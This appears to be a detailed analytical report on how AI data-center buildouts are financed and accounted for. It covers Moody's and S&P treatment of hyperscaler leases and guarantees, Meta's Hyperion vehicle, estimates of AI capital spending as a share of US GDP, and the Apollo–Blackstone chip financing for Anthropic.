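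Moody's could overcorrect, however. Meta can't both renew the lease on a building and leave it, so adding the full rent and the full guarantee for the same building would overstate what Meta could owe. Meta would also presumably renew only if the data center earned more than it cost, whereas a payment under the guarantee brings in nothing. And if Meta really is free to leave, treating all 16 years of rent as debt would penalize it for an option that makes it safer. An estimate based on the likely length of the lease would avoid most of these problems, but it would depend heavily on Moody's own guess about demand in the 2030s.

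Beignet had hired S&P to analyze the deal, while Moody's did not rate the bonds. Borrowers also pay for most of Moody's ratings, so S&P's fee alone is weak evidence about which agency is right.

IFR did not expect the report to threaten the ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, which had little debt for their size. Oracle was more exposed because of its lower rating. A technology analyst at a large bank told the magazine that if these structures stopped working, the companies would have to put much more of their spending on their own books.

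### What Meta's auditor flagged

Meta's auditor, EY, raised the separate question of whether Beignet's $27.3 billion of bonds belonged on Meta's balance sheet. A company has to include a special-purpose vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it effectively controls the vehicle. To have control, the company must not only bear much of the risk but also have the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance. Meta maintained that it did not have this power over Beignet.

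EY accepted Meta's conclusion and gave the accounts a clean opinion. But it listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label US auditors must use for important items that required especially difficult judgment. EY found the decision "especially challenging" to audit because it had to work out which activities mattered most and who directed them.

The label shows that the decision was a close one, not that EY thought Meta was wrong. IFR's columnist warned other companies against using the deal as a template, since another auditor could reach the opposite conclusion about a similar structure. S&P had noted that the site's importance to Meta's business would normally be a reason to count the debt as Meta's, but it decided that Meta had enough freedom to leave.

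Meta keeps the bonds off its balance sheet because it does not control Beignet. It also leaves out the later rent because it may not renew the leases, and the guarantee because it probably won't leave. If Meta had included Beignet in its accounts, the bonds would have appeared on its balance sheet immediately, and the accounting for the leases and the guarantee would have mattered much less.

### Whether anyone has changed the treatment since

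Gonzales and Drake published a new count in September 2026. By then the same five companies had about $2.8 trillion of AI-related commitments off their balance sheets, compared with $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). A Chinese report on the same research, 杨, in *警示AI信用风险*, gave the breakdown:

| Commitments off the balance sheet ($bn) | February 2026 count or previous year | September 2026 count |
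|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | 662 | More than 1,000 |
| Purchase commitments | 528 | 1,570 |
| Guarantees | 51 | 137 |

Companies kept making these deals after the February report. Leases not yet begun had grown by more than half, and guarantees had more than doubled. Moody's again noted that the companies were following the rules and would not end up paying the full amount. Neither article reported that Moody's had begun adding renewal rent or guarantees to any company's debt.

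Other counts from the same months were similar. Axios reported that in August, Morgan Stanley put the five hyperscalers' leases that had not yet begun at $1.1 trillion. Microsoft's alone rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin's *Off balance sheet on the mind*.

The overall totals vary more because they cover different companies and different commitments. The rating agency KBRA (2026) reached $3.2 trillion in August by including Nvidia and Broadcom, a chipmaker that has backed payments for Anthropic's chips. The Federal Reserve counted the same seven companies in November and found more than $1 trillion of leases and more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed warned these undiscounted sums were "not directly comparable" with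 debt. Moody's had given the same caveat in its footnote.

S&P has become more cautious in its public comments, but there is no sign that it has changed its treatment of Hyperion. In August 2026, S&P Global Ratings acknowledged that special-purpose vehicles and residual value guarantees complicated credit analysis. In October, its head of digital infrastructure, Mark Habib, went further and told reporters it was "safe to assume" that the hyperscalers had more debt than S&P could see, because they did not have to report all of it and S&P did not rate every deal. He had no estimate of the missing amount and saw no need to change any ratings for now, according to Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*.

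Habib's comment points to a weakness in both agencies' approach, which is that they can adjust for a guarantee only if they know its terms. Outsiders can debate Hyperion only because Meta published the length of its leases, the threshold and the conditions for a payout. A company that considered a similar guarantee too small to describe separately would disclose much less.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, could settle part of the dispute by changing the tests or requiring more disclosure. Its review of the lease standard, completed in November 2025, gave it little reason to rewrite the standard. The review found that investors were getting better information, although many companies had found the standard hard to adopt (Garwood, 2025, *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Leases Standard*). But the board's investor advisers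 discussed leases of technology assets that month, along with the rules on when a company must include another entity's debts in its own accounts (Deloitte, 2026, *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap*).

On April 6, 2026, FASB opened a research project on data-center investment and private credit. Bloomberg Government's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026) explained that such a project only gathers information to help the board decide whether to consider new rules. FASB gave no date for that decision, according to CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026).

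On May 13, FASB agreed to work on new private-credit disclosures for investment companies but did not add data-center leases to its agenda, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026). Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes* reported that FASB's chair, Richard Jones, mentioned two other projects related to data centers, one on contracts to buy power and one on payments to customers. Neither project would change the tests for renewals or guarantees.

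Unless FASB changes the accounting rules before Hyperion's leases begin in 2029, Meta can record the present value of the first four years' rent, about $11 billion at a 5% discount rate, and leave out the renewals and the guarantee.

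## What Moody's had said by late May 2026

The Moody's warning in the press reports of May 29 and 30, 2026, repeated earlier material. The $662 billion figure for leases came from the report that Gonzales and Drake published on February 23, which Lichtenberg covered in *Fortune* two days later. The sentence about "huge energy requirements" and uncertain computing needs was more than a year old. Moody's does not appear to have published a report, given an interview or changed a rating in May that would explain the new headlines.

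### Where the late-May warning came from

One of the reports was *662 Billion Reasons To Worry* from ZeroHedge, a markets site with an anti-establishment slant. A summary posted under the same headline on May 30, 2026, put the lease figure next to the Apollo and Blackstone deal and an estimate that data-center spending had reached about 2% of US GDP. Of these three, only the deal was recent news. It was not directly connected to the leases, because Anthropic is not one of the five companies whose leases Moody's counted.

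| Warning | When Moody's first gave it |
|---|---|
| "Huge energy requirements" and uncertain computing needs | May 7, 2025, in a podcast summary |
| Trouble at one AI company could spread to others and their lenders | By January 2026, in a report on how an AI bust might spread |
| $662 billion of leases not yet begun, more than the companies' adjusted debt | February 23, 2026 |

Moody's released the 12-minute podcast episode on May 7, 2025, and repeated the episode's summary on an undated web page. Anyone who found that page in 2026 could easily have thought the warning was current.

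The May 30 summary also left out the caveat that the $662 billion is undiscounted, so comparing it directly with debt makes it look too large. But the figure was for the end of 2025, and the companies had probably signed many more leases by May.

### Moody's view of the borrowers that spring

Moody's still had a high opinion of most of the companies whose leases it was worried about. Gonzales and Drake listed their ratings on the first page of the February report:

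| Company | Rating | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | Stable |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | Stable |
| Meta | Aa3 | Stable |
| Amazon | A1 | Positive |
| Oracle | Baa2 | Negative |

The outlook shows which way Moody's thinks a rating is more likely to move, so Moody's was considering a higher rating for Amazon while warning that Amazon and the others had large off-balance-sheet commitments. Oracle was the only one of these companies with a rating close to junk.

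Moody's was more worried about how losses might spread. In a report covered by ThinkAdvisor (2026) on January 21, it noted that AI start-ups had received more than half of all venture capital invested in the first half of 2025. Banks were exposed mostly through their loans to private-credit and private-equity firms. Moody's thought a bubble might burst if a large AI company reported weak earnings, or if investors came to doubt that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic would ever generate much cash. About four months later, Apollo and Blackstone were selling debt that depended on Anthropic's cash flow.

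Moody's was even more worried about OpenAI. By February 23, it had published a separate report whose title called OpenAI's "huge footprint" a risk. Moody's had already raised the problem in 2025, after OpenAI signed its $300 billion contract with Oracle. According to Oninvest's *Oracle's contract with OpenAI has worried Moody's*, Moody's saw a significant counterparty risk, meaning Oracle could be left with the costs if OpenAI failed to pay. Moody's did not change Oracle's rating at the time. Shareholders welcomed the contract, which had helped push Oracle's shares up 83% since the start of that year.

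### The larger figures came in July

Moody's did not publish two other figures, $1.2 trillion of commitments and $460 billion of direct debt, until late July 2026. They appeared in a report on how AI was turning software companies into owners of expensive infrastructure. Zhitong Finance's *Moody's warns of AI investment frenzy impacting tech giants' financial soundness* gives the fullest account of what the two figures cover.

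| | February report | July report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle | The same five and CoreWeave |
| All lease commitments | $969 billion | About $1.2 trillion |
| Leases not yet begun | $662 billion | More than $820 billion |
| Debt | About $586 billion (adjusted) | About $460 billion (direct) |

The last row compares two different measures of debt, so the apparent drop doesn't mean that debt fell. Adjusted debt includes leases that have begun, while direct debt appears to cover only what the companies have borrowed. The five hyperscalers' adjusted debt was about $770 billion by the middle of 2026, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). That was roughly 30% more than six months earlier.

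Some later articles misdescribed the $1.2 trillion. Benzinga's *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech's $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI* (2026) treated all of it as off the balance sheet, but nearly $400 billion was for data centers already in use, and the companies should have recorded those leases on their balance sheets at a discounted value. D'Assier's *the price of the ai buildout* called the total "commitments for 2026", but the rent is due over many years.

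In its July report, Moody's raised its forecast for the six companies' capital expenditure to about $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, from $500 billion and $600 billion in its January outlook. Kevin McNeil, a vice president at Moody's, said in a podcast quoted by The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* that this would reduce the companies' free cash flow and turn it negative in some cases. Even so, Moody's thought the investment-grade ratings of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were safe for now. Demand was strong, and cloud companies had signed long-term customer contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

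### How Moody's rated WULF Compute

WULF Compute is the TeraWulf company behind the New York data centers that Fluidstack is renting with Google's support. Moody's gave it a corporate family rating of Ba2, two steps below investment grade. This type of rating covers a company's debts as a whole. Moody's explained its reasoning in *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*.

The main strength was the rent from long leases, which covered most of the site's capacity. Google had agreed to support Fluidstack's leases, and Fluidstack was the largest tenant.

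Even with Google's support, WULF Compute is rated nine steps below Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's promise does not cover construction risk, so lenders still carry it. Moody's also considered the company's dependence on a few tenants and its experience in the sector. TeraWulf's earlier business was mining bitcoin, which is very different from building data centers for demanding customers.

The terms of the debt offset some of these risks. Rent goes into a controlled account, known as a lockbox, and pays the company's obligations in a fixed order, so the owner cannot take the money first. A reserve account holds cash for debt payments in case the rent is late. Limits on further borrowing stop WULF Compute from adding new lenders with claims on the same rent. The company must also repay part of the debt during the leases, so it will owe less when they end.

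A landlord with a long lease may still have to refinance a loan that falls due before the lease ends. In October 2026, Blue Owl, Ares and Blackstone pointed to their tenants' long contracts, while Moody's drew attention to construction setbacks and loans due in 2027–29, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026).

### What can make a chip loan investment grade

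Moody's also gives investment-grade ratings to some loans for chips. In the webinar *Credit trends in recent US data center and GPU financings* (2026), Moody's analysts discussed the features that support these ratings, how a project divides its risks, whether it has enough insurance and whether a lease can pass to another tenant.

A chip loan must be repaid faster than a building loan because chips lose their value sooner. For example, a lender might lend $1 billion at 6% for chips that a tenant has agreed to rent for five years, with the borrower repaying the loan in equal yearly installments.

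| Repayment period | Yearly payment | Still owed when the five-year lease ends |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $237 million | Nothing |
| Seven years | $179 million | $328 million |

The five-year loan is safer for the lender because repayment does not depend on the chips being worth anything at the end, but the tenant has to pay about a third more each year. Under the seven-year loan, the old chips have to earn or sell for $328 million, which a faster new generation could make impossible.

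Even the five-year loan depends on the tenant staying in business. If the tenant fails after two years, the borrower still owes $635 million. If the chips then sell for half their original price, the lender loses $135 million. A backstop from a strong company can prevent that loss. In the Apollo and Blackstone deal for Anthropic's chips, Broadcom backed the senior tranches to make them cheaper, according to the trade publication Capacity.

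A loan with such a backstop could deserve an investment-grade rating even if the tenant did not. An investor would learn very little from the rating about whether the tenant could afford the chips.

### Why Moody's can warn about the sector and still rate its deals highly

The contracts behind a highly rated deal often move risk from bondholders to someone else. S&P's analysts considered the Hyperion project fairly risky, according to The Information, but thought Meta's backing lowered the risk to bondholders. That backing also adds to what Meta may owe, so an agency can rate the bonds highly and still worry about the guarantee.

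Moody's also says that its ratings do not cover market value, price swings or how easily an investor can sell. If investors became nervous about AI, a data-center bond's price could fall 10% without a change in its rating, as long as Moody's still expected the borrower to pay.

Ratings also give little information about how many deals might fail together. Suppose an insurer owns ten loans, each with a 1% chance of default. If the borrowers have nothing in common, the chance that at least five default is about one in 40 million. If all ten depend on rent from the same company, there is a 1% chance that they all default at once. Each loan might deserve the same rating in both cases, but the insurer would be much more likely to take heavy losses in the second.

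AI data centers are closer to the second case. In July, Moody's described a circular pattern in which cloud companies invest in labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then buy computing power from the cloud companies. It warned that several companies' risks could rise together if demand fell short of expectations. According to d'Assier, more than half of Oracle's AI-related spending was reportedly tied to OpenAI.

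The individual ratings could still be wrong. Many of them depend on the tenant's rating, so a mistake about one tenant can affect many deals. The agencies already disagree about Oracle. S&P cut it to one step above junk in June 2026. In July, Moody's still rated it one step higher, at Baa2, with a negative outlook. If Moody's also cut Oracle's rating, it would probably have to reconsider its ratings of debt that depends on Oracle's rent.

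### The objection that borrowers pay for ratings

Moody's discloses that most companies whose debt it rates agreed to pay it before it assigned the rating. This gives Moody's a reason to rate generously, since a borrower that expects a low rating can go to another agency. The best-known precedent is the AAA ratings that the main agencies gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

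GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* questioned whether the agencies were again being too generous. One of its examples was SpaceX, which also has an AI business. SpaceX was losing money when it sought $20 billion from the bond market in June 2026, ten days after its stock-market listing, but Moody's rated it Baa1, and S&P and Fitch also rated it investment grade. Its $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities is a good argument for those ratings. GlobalCapital objected that a high share price cannot repay debt and that AI companies were producing little free cash flow.

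Moody's responds that it has policies and procedures to protect the independence of its ratings. Every year it also publishes information about its directors' ties to companies it rates, and about rated companies that own more than 5% of its parent, Moody's Corporation. These disclosures help with conflicts from personal ties and ownership, but they do not remove the incentive created by the fee.

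Moody's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. It rated WULF Compute as junk, and Gonzales and Drake criticized the limits of the accounting that several large borrowers relied on. But Moody's also uses the WULF Compute rating to market its ratings business, presenting it as a case study on its website with an invitation to contact its team.

The agencies also never review some of the debt. David Tsui, a managing director at S&P, told The Information that "there are a lot of things that don't come to us" and that he did not know whether those deals were as sound as the ones S&P had reviewed. He said S&P could not see inside OpenAI, whose commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Borrowers that would get a poor rating can often go to private lenders that don't require one, so Moody's and S&P's published ratings may make AI debt look safer than it is.

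## Torsten Slok's figures on data-center spending and US GDP

The $646 billion figure for data-center spending in the late-May press reports, about 2% of US GDP, was also about three months old. Slok, Shah and Galwankar (2026) had published it in *Putting the total amount of hyperscaler capex into perspective*, in a February chart book for Apollo. Lichtenberg quoted it on February 25 in his *Fortune* article about Moody's count of leases.

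Apollo does not appear to have published a new edition of the chart book in May. *662 Billion Reasons To Worry* gave the same total and percentage as the February edition. Slok's new work that month was on other measures. In mid-May he estimated that AI accounted for 38% of high-yield bond issuance, according to crypto.news' *AI is no longer just an equity story*. That estimate was newer than the $646 billion figure and more relevant to debt. On May 22, *IT Capex Now Accounts for More Than a Third of S&P 500* (Slok, 2026) covered the technology sector's share of investment by large US companies.

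### What the $646 billion counts

The chart book adds up the 2026 capital expenditure that analysts expected from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, using data from FactSet, a financial data company. Dividing that total by US GDP, roughly $32 trillion a year, gives the 2%.

The $646 billion was therefore a full-year forecast. By late May the companies had reported only their first-quarter spending, about $150 billion. The economics writer Matthew Klein (2026) calculated in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* that this was also about 2% of the quarter's GDP, up from 1% a year earlier. The forecast was plausible, since four quarters at that rate would total $600 billion and spending was still rising.

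But capital expenditure by these five companies differs from spending on data centers. It includes offices and, at Amazon, warehouses, but leaves out spending by landlords and by neoclouds such as CoreWeave. When a hyperscaler rents a data center under an ordinary lease, the landlord pays for the construction, and the cost never appears in the hyperscaler's capital expenditure. Slok's $646 billion therefore leaves out much of the construction behind Moody's $662 billion of future leases.

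Some of the companies include finance leases in the capital expenditure figures they give on earnings calls, and others don't, according to *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI added up cash spending and new finance leases from the companies' filings and got nearly $500 billion for 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for the same year. Epoch AI calculated that spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 if it kept growing at 70% a year, $124 billion more than analysts expected in February.

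### Singapore, Sweden and Argentina

Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, the web post that accompanied the charts, described the spending as "roughly equivalent to the size of GDP for Singapore, Sweden and Argentina". This is the chart book's best-known comparison, but BitcoinEthereumNews' *AI boom faces 45% recession risk as tech giants hide $662 billion* misreported it as the three countries' "combined economies" rather than the GDP of each.

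Slok's chart, which uses World Bank data, lists Argentina's GDP as $683 billion, Sweden's as $662 billion and Singapore's as $574 billion. Their combined GDP is about $1.9 trillion, three times the hyperscalers' spending, so the comparison works only for each country separately.

The list in Apollo's post makes the mistake easy because readers can't tell, without opening the charts, whether to add the countries together. One item compares the spending with the combined military budgets of Germany, France, the UK, Japan, Italy and Canada, while another compares it with the stock markets of Belgium, Denmark and Indonesia individually. The May 30 summary of the ZeroHedge article avoided the problem by writing "countries like Singapore and Sweden".

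### Getting from 2% to 0.8%

Slok's 2% is a ratio of spending to GDP, just as a country's debt can be 100% of its GDP. It is not data centers' share of the US economy, because GDP measures only production inside the country. The five companies also build in Europe and Asia, and many of the chips they install in the US come from Taiwan.

The usual formula for GDP adds consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center in Texas, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. If the company builds the same data center in Ireland, US GDP rises only by the value of whatever American suppliers sell to the project.

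Epoch AI therefore started from government statistics on spending inside the US. It estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, spending was about 0.8% of GDP for AI infrastructure and 1.5% for all computing infrastructure. Keel Infrastructure's *Digital Power Weekly* (2026) repeated the 1.5% figure in June without the 0.8% figure.

According to Epoch AI's notes on the method, the estimate combines spending on computers, data-center construction and networking equipment. Data for the first two, which are the largest, come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Census Bureau respectively. Epoch AI worked out spending on networking equipment from the sales of suppliers such as Arista and Nvidia. Businesses would have bought some computers anyway, so Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend to the present and attributed only the spending above it to AI. That ordinary spending on computers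 accounts for most of the difference between 0.8% and 1.5%.

Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the relevant networking equipment goes to the US, which it says is roughly the US share of hyperscalers' capital expenditure. With that share and annual GDP of $32 trillion, the estimates line up as follows:

| Measure | $bn a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' worldwide capex, forecast for 2026 | 646 | 2.0% |
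| Their actual first-quarter spending, times four | 600 | 1.9% |
| The US part of that spending, at 70% | 420 | 1.3% |
| All computing infrastructure in the US, first quarter | 480 | 1.5% |
| The part attributed to AI | 260 | 0.8% |

Foreign spending accounts for about half of the gap between Slok's figure and Epoch AI's. The rest, from 1.3% to 0.8%, is harder to explain. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure includes warehouses, land and the replacement of ordinary servers, all of which Epoch AI leaves out or treats as normal. But Epoch AI includes data centers built by landlords and neoclouds. A company may also record a purchase in a different quarter than the BEA does. Klein, too, had difficulty matching the companies' accounts with the official data.

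Even the 0.8% is not a share of US production, because the BEA counts an imported server as investment when an American business buys it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts computing equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, which would be $280 billion of the $420 billion in the table. If all of that equipment were imported, the remaining $140 billion for buildings and power would be roughly 0.4% of GDP. The true figure could be higher, because American companies assemble some of the servers and design most of the chips, or lower, because some of the power equipment is also imported.

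The distinction matters most for claims about growth. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the five companies' spending rose by about 1% of GDP, while GDP grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. Those figures do not establish that data centers produced a sixth of the growth. Klein warned that there was "much less than meets the eye", although he thought the official statistics might also be missing some of the activity.

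In November, Slok (2026) made a larger claim in *The Daily Spark*, estimating that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to real GDP over three quarters, or 65% of all growth. He noted that he had not subtracted imports, so the true contribution was probably smaller. He also named software as one of the two largest contributors. But Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, found that business investment in software was growing no faster than before ChatGPT. If so, much of the software spending in Slok's total would probably have happened without AI.

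### Estimates from 2% to 3.6%

The official figures in Klein's November article were also rising quickly. US businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% in 2009–2024. This total isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 1.5%, because it includes all telecoms equipment, most of which has little to do with AI. The excess over the 2009–2024 average is more comparable. It was 1.2% of GDP, compared with Epoch AI's 0.8% two quarters earlier.

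Roeloffs (2026) reports in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* that the research firm TS Lombard also arrived at 2% of GDP for 2026 in June. It expected $800 billion of spending worldwide, with more than 80% of it in the US. That US share is at least $640 billion, almost exactly Slok's total, but the two figures do not confirm each other because TS Lombard's covers only US spending, while Slok's covers five companies' spending worldwide. If 80% of Slok's $646 billion was in the US, his figure would fall to 1.6% of GDP.

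Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is much higher, at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He based it on planned data centers instead of company budgets. He put the cost of one gigawatt at about $41 billion, well above Cleary Gottlieb's range of $21 billion to $31 billion. He estimated that developers would complete 183 gigawatts in the US by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion. Early work on another 118 gigawatts, due after 2032, brings the total to $10.3 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion a year.

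Slok's measure counts spending by all data-center developers, on power supply as well as chips. It assumes they find enough electricity, customers and money for 183 gigawatts. If they completed only two-thirds of the work on time, the average would drop to about 2.4% of GDP.

The choice of years also affects how AI compares with earlier booms. Van Nieuwerburgh found that the AI buildout would be larger, relative to the economy, than the canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecoms. In October, Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, drew on his historical research and ranked AI second:

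| Buildout | Years | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.3% |
| AI | 2022–2029 | 1.9% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.1% |
| Highways | 1956–1973 | 1.1% |
| Canals | 1838–1841 | 0.8% |
| Electrification | 1905–1920 | 0.5% |

Apollo's average for AI is lower because it covers only the hyperscalers and begins in 2022, when they spent little by today's standards. Railroads rank first partly because Americans kept building them for 25 years. When the chart book came out, the figures for half of Apollo's AI period, counting 2026, were still forecasts.

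### The August update

Slok returned to the subject on August 6 in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), which put hyperscaler spending at 0.3% of GDP in 2019 and 1.4% in 2025. Analysts expected it to be roughly 3% in every year from 2027 to 2029. Slok compared this with telecoms in the late 1990s and the housing boom that ended in 2005.

| | Telecoms | Housing | Hyperscalers |
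|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share of GDP | 1.2% (2000) | 6.6% (2005) | 3.1% (2027, forecast) |
| Total rise, in percentage points | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Fastest rise per year, in percentage points | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

AI spending would be more than twice the telecoms peak and less than half the housing peak, but it is rising faster than either did. Slok thought the speed mattered more than the level, because GDP growth depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next. If companies invest 3% of GDP every year, the investment keeps people employed but adds little to growth.

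Slok worried most about a decline in AI spending, which he warned could be about as fast as the rise. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and he blamed this fall for the severity of the recession. Telecoms investment fell much less, during the mildest recession since the Second World War. Judging by housing, AI spending could fall even faster than it rose, since housing investment fell by more than one percentage point of GDP a year after rising by at most half a point a year.

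The comparison with housing probably exaggerates the danger to the US economy, though. Home builders used American labor and mostly local materials, so nearly all of the drop in spending reduced US production. If hyperscaler spending fell from 3.1% of GDP back to 1.4%, about 30% of the cut would be to spending abroad. Much of the rest would be to spending on imported equipment, which would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. On the same rough assumptions as before, US production would directly lose about 0.4% of GDP. A crash in technology shares could do more damage than that by making households poorer.

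The telecoms comparison has a different weakness, because its peak depends on which companies are counted. In the February chart book, Slok and colleagues measured the telecoms boom by the spending of ten companies, which included Finland's Nokia and Canada's Nortel but left out many American telephone and cable companies.

The forecasts for AI have also changed a great deal. Apollo's own publications contain four different totals for 2026:

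| Date of forecast | Hyperscaler capex in 2026 | Share of $32 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $465 billion | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | $646 billion | 2.0% |
| October 2026 | $892 billion | 2.8% |
| December 2026 | About $1 trillion | 3.1% |

The last of these comes from Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*. If it is right, hyperscalers' spending reached the share of GDP in 2026 that Slok had expected for 2027, rising 1.7 percentage points in one year instead of two. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more computing, because GPUs and memory chips were in short supply. Apollo's definition of a hyperscaler also varies. Its *Consensus Just Revised Up Capex for Hyperscalers*, published in July 2026, left out Oracle.

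By December, analysts expected spending to double again to about $2 trillion by 2030, but to grow much more slowly in 2027. Apollo thought this made the buildout more vulnerable to higher financing costs or political opposition. Analysts' forecasts have been wrong by half within a year, so they are a weak basis for predicting what companies will spend in 2029.

### What the ratio means for lenders

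How much the five hyperscalers need to borrow, and whether they can repay it, depends on their own income rather than on their spending as a share of GDP. Suppose they spend $646 billion, or 2% of GDP, in one year. If their businesses bring in $700 billion of cash that year, they could pay for everything without borrowing. If they bring in only $500 billion, they would have to borrow the other $146 billion.

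Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison of capital expenditure with operating cash flow is therefore more useful to a lender. He found that the five companies' capital expenditure had risen from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In 2026, it would exceed $800 billion and surpass their operating cash flow for the first time. In September, Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* similarly noted that the case for lending to these companies depended on their operating cash flow tripling to $2 trillion.

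The GDP ratio also doesn't show who owes the money or on what terms. A sudden cut in spending would help some lenders and hurt others. If a hyperscaler spent $50 billion less on chips, it would have $50 billion more to repay its bonds. The losses would fall on lenders to the suppliers, landlords and neoclouds that had counted on the spending.

Investment that is a small share of GDP can still cause large losses. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in Slok's data, and the recession that followed was mild. But WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the ten companies in his February comparison, went bankrupt in 2002, and their creditors lost billions of dollars.

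The ratio is more useful for judging how far trouble could spread. If data-center spending equals 2% or 3% of GDP, a sharp fall in it could weaken many borrowers at once, including some with no connection to AI. An insurer that owned data-center debt and ordinary corporate bonds might then lose money on both.

The February chart book also compares the hyperscalers' planned spending with US banks' total lending, which grew by $711 billion in 2025. The planned spending was 91% of that increase. If the hyperscalers had needed to borrow all of it from banks, other lending could hardly have grown unless the banks lent much more than the year before. This helps to explain why so much of the borrowed money came from bond investors and private credit.

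### Slok's position at Apollo

Apollo had a direct interest in how investors saw AI debt. It was one of the lenders to Meta's Hyperion project, and in late May it was selling the debt that financed Anthropic's chips. Outside institutions bought about half of that debt, and Apollo bought part of the rest with money it manages, according to Private Equity Wire's *Apollo and Blackstone close landmark $35bn Anthropic AI chip financing deal*.

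This is a weak reason to doubt the 2% figure. Slok took the spending figures from FactSet, and anyone can divide them by GDP. Klein got the same share from the companies' published accounts. The February chart book made no claim about whether data-center debt was safe. Later press reports used its figures as part of a warning.

Apollo's financial interest matters more in *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum in June, because it discusses the kinds of loans that Apollo sells. Slok argued that many private data-center loans are guaranteed by hyperscalers or chipmakers and also backed by land and GPUs as collateral. In his view, they have the same underlying risk as those companies' bonds, plus extra protection. He suggested that such loans might do better than public bonds if AI disappointed, and that regulators should examine public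 markets at least as closely as private ones.

The argument is sound for a loan with an unconditional guarantee. It is weaker for a loan like TeraWulf's, because Google's promise does not cover the construction period. Slok also wrote that the collateral had a long useful life, which is true of land and buildings but not of GPUs.

His second argument for private lending was that pension funds and insurers provide much of the money. Unlike bank depositors, their customers cannot all withdraw their savings overnight, so lenders are less likely to have to sell in a panic. Slok therefore expected any correction to be slower and more orderly than earlier technology crashes. Patient lenders can still lose money, though they may take longer to discover the losses.

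In his June paper, Slok wrote that demand for AI computing was unlikely to hit a structural ceiling, but some of his notes that summer were less optimistic. On July 29, Apollo's *The Market Is Asking Questions* raised the possibility that demand would level off well below the capacity under construction and leave a glut of "expensive, rapidly depreciating infrastructure". Three weeks earlier, Apollo's *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone’s Problem* had described how revenue could arrive late while spending commitments and depreciation stayed on schedule. Slok also discussed the threat from AI debt to the US bond market with Patterson and Mallaby in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations.

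## The $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic, May and June 2026

While Slok was defending private loans to AI companies, Apollo was completing what it called the largest private financing ever. In June 2026, Apollo, Blackstone, a group of banks and other investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). The SPV buys tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's custom AI chips, and rents them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google, has promised to make up the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

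### How $36 billion became $35 billion

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported on May 9 that Apollo and Blackstone were discussing about $35 billion of financing for Broadcom. On May 28 Bloomberg reported that the two firms were offering about $36 billion of debt to other investors. According to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026), the firms expected to finish the deal the following week and planned to keep large parts of the debt themselves, though the terms could still change.

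They changed only slightly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the tranches as Apollo and Blackstone marketed them, and Quartz, citing Bloomberg, gives them as sold.

| $bn | Marketed in late May | Sold in June |
|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | 6 | 6 |
| A2 notes | 25 | 24 |
| B notes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total debt | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| Part with Broadcom's support | 31 | 30 |

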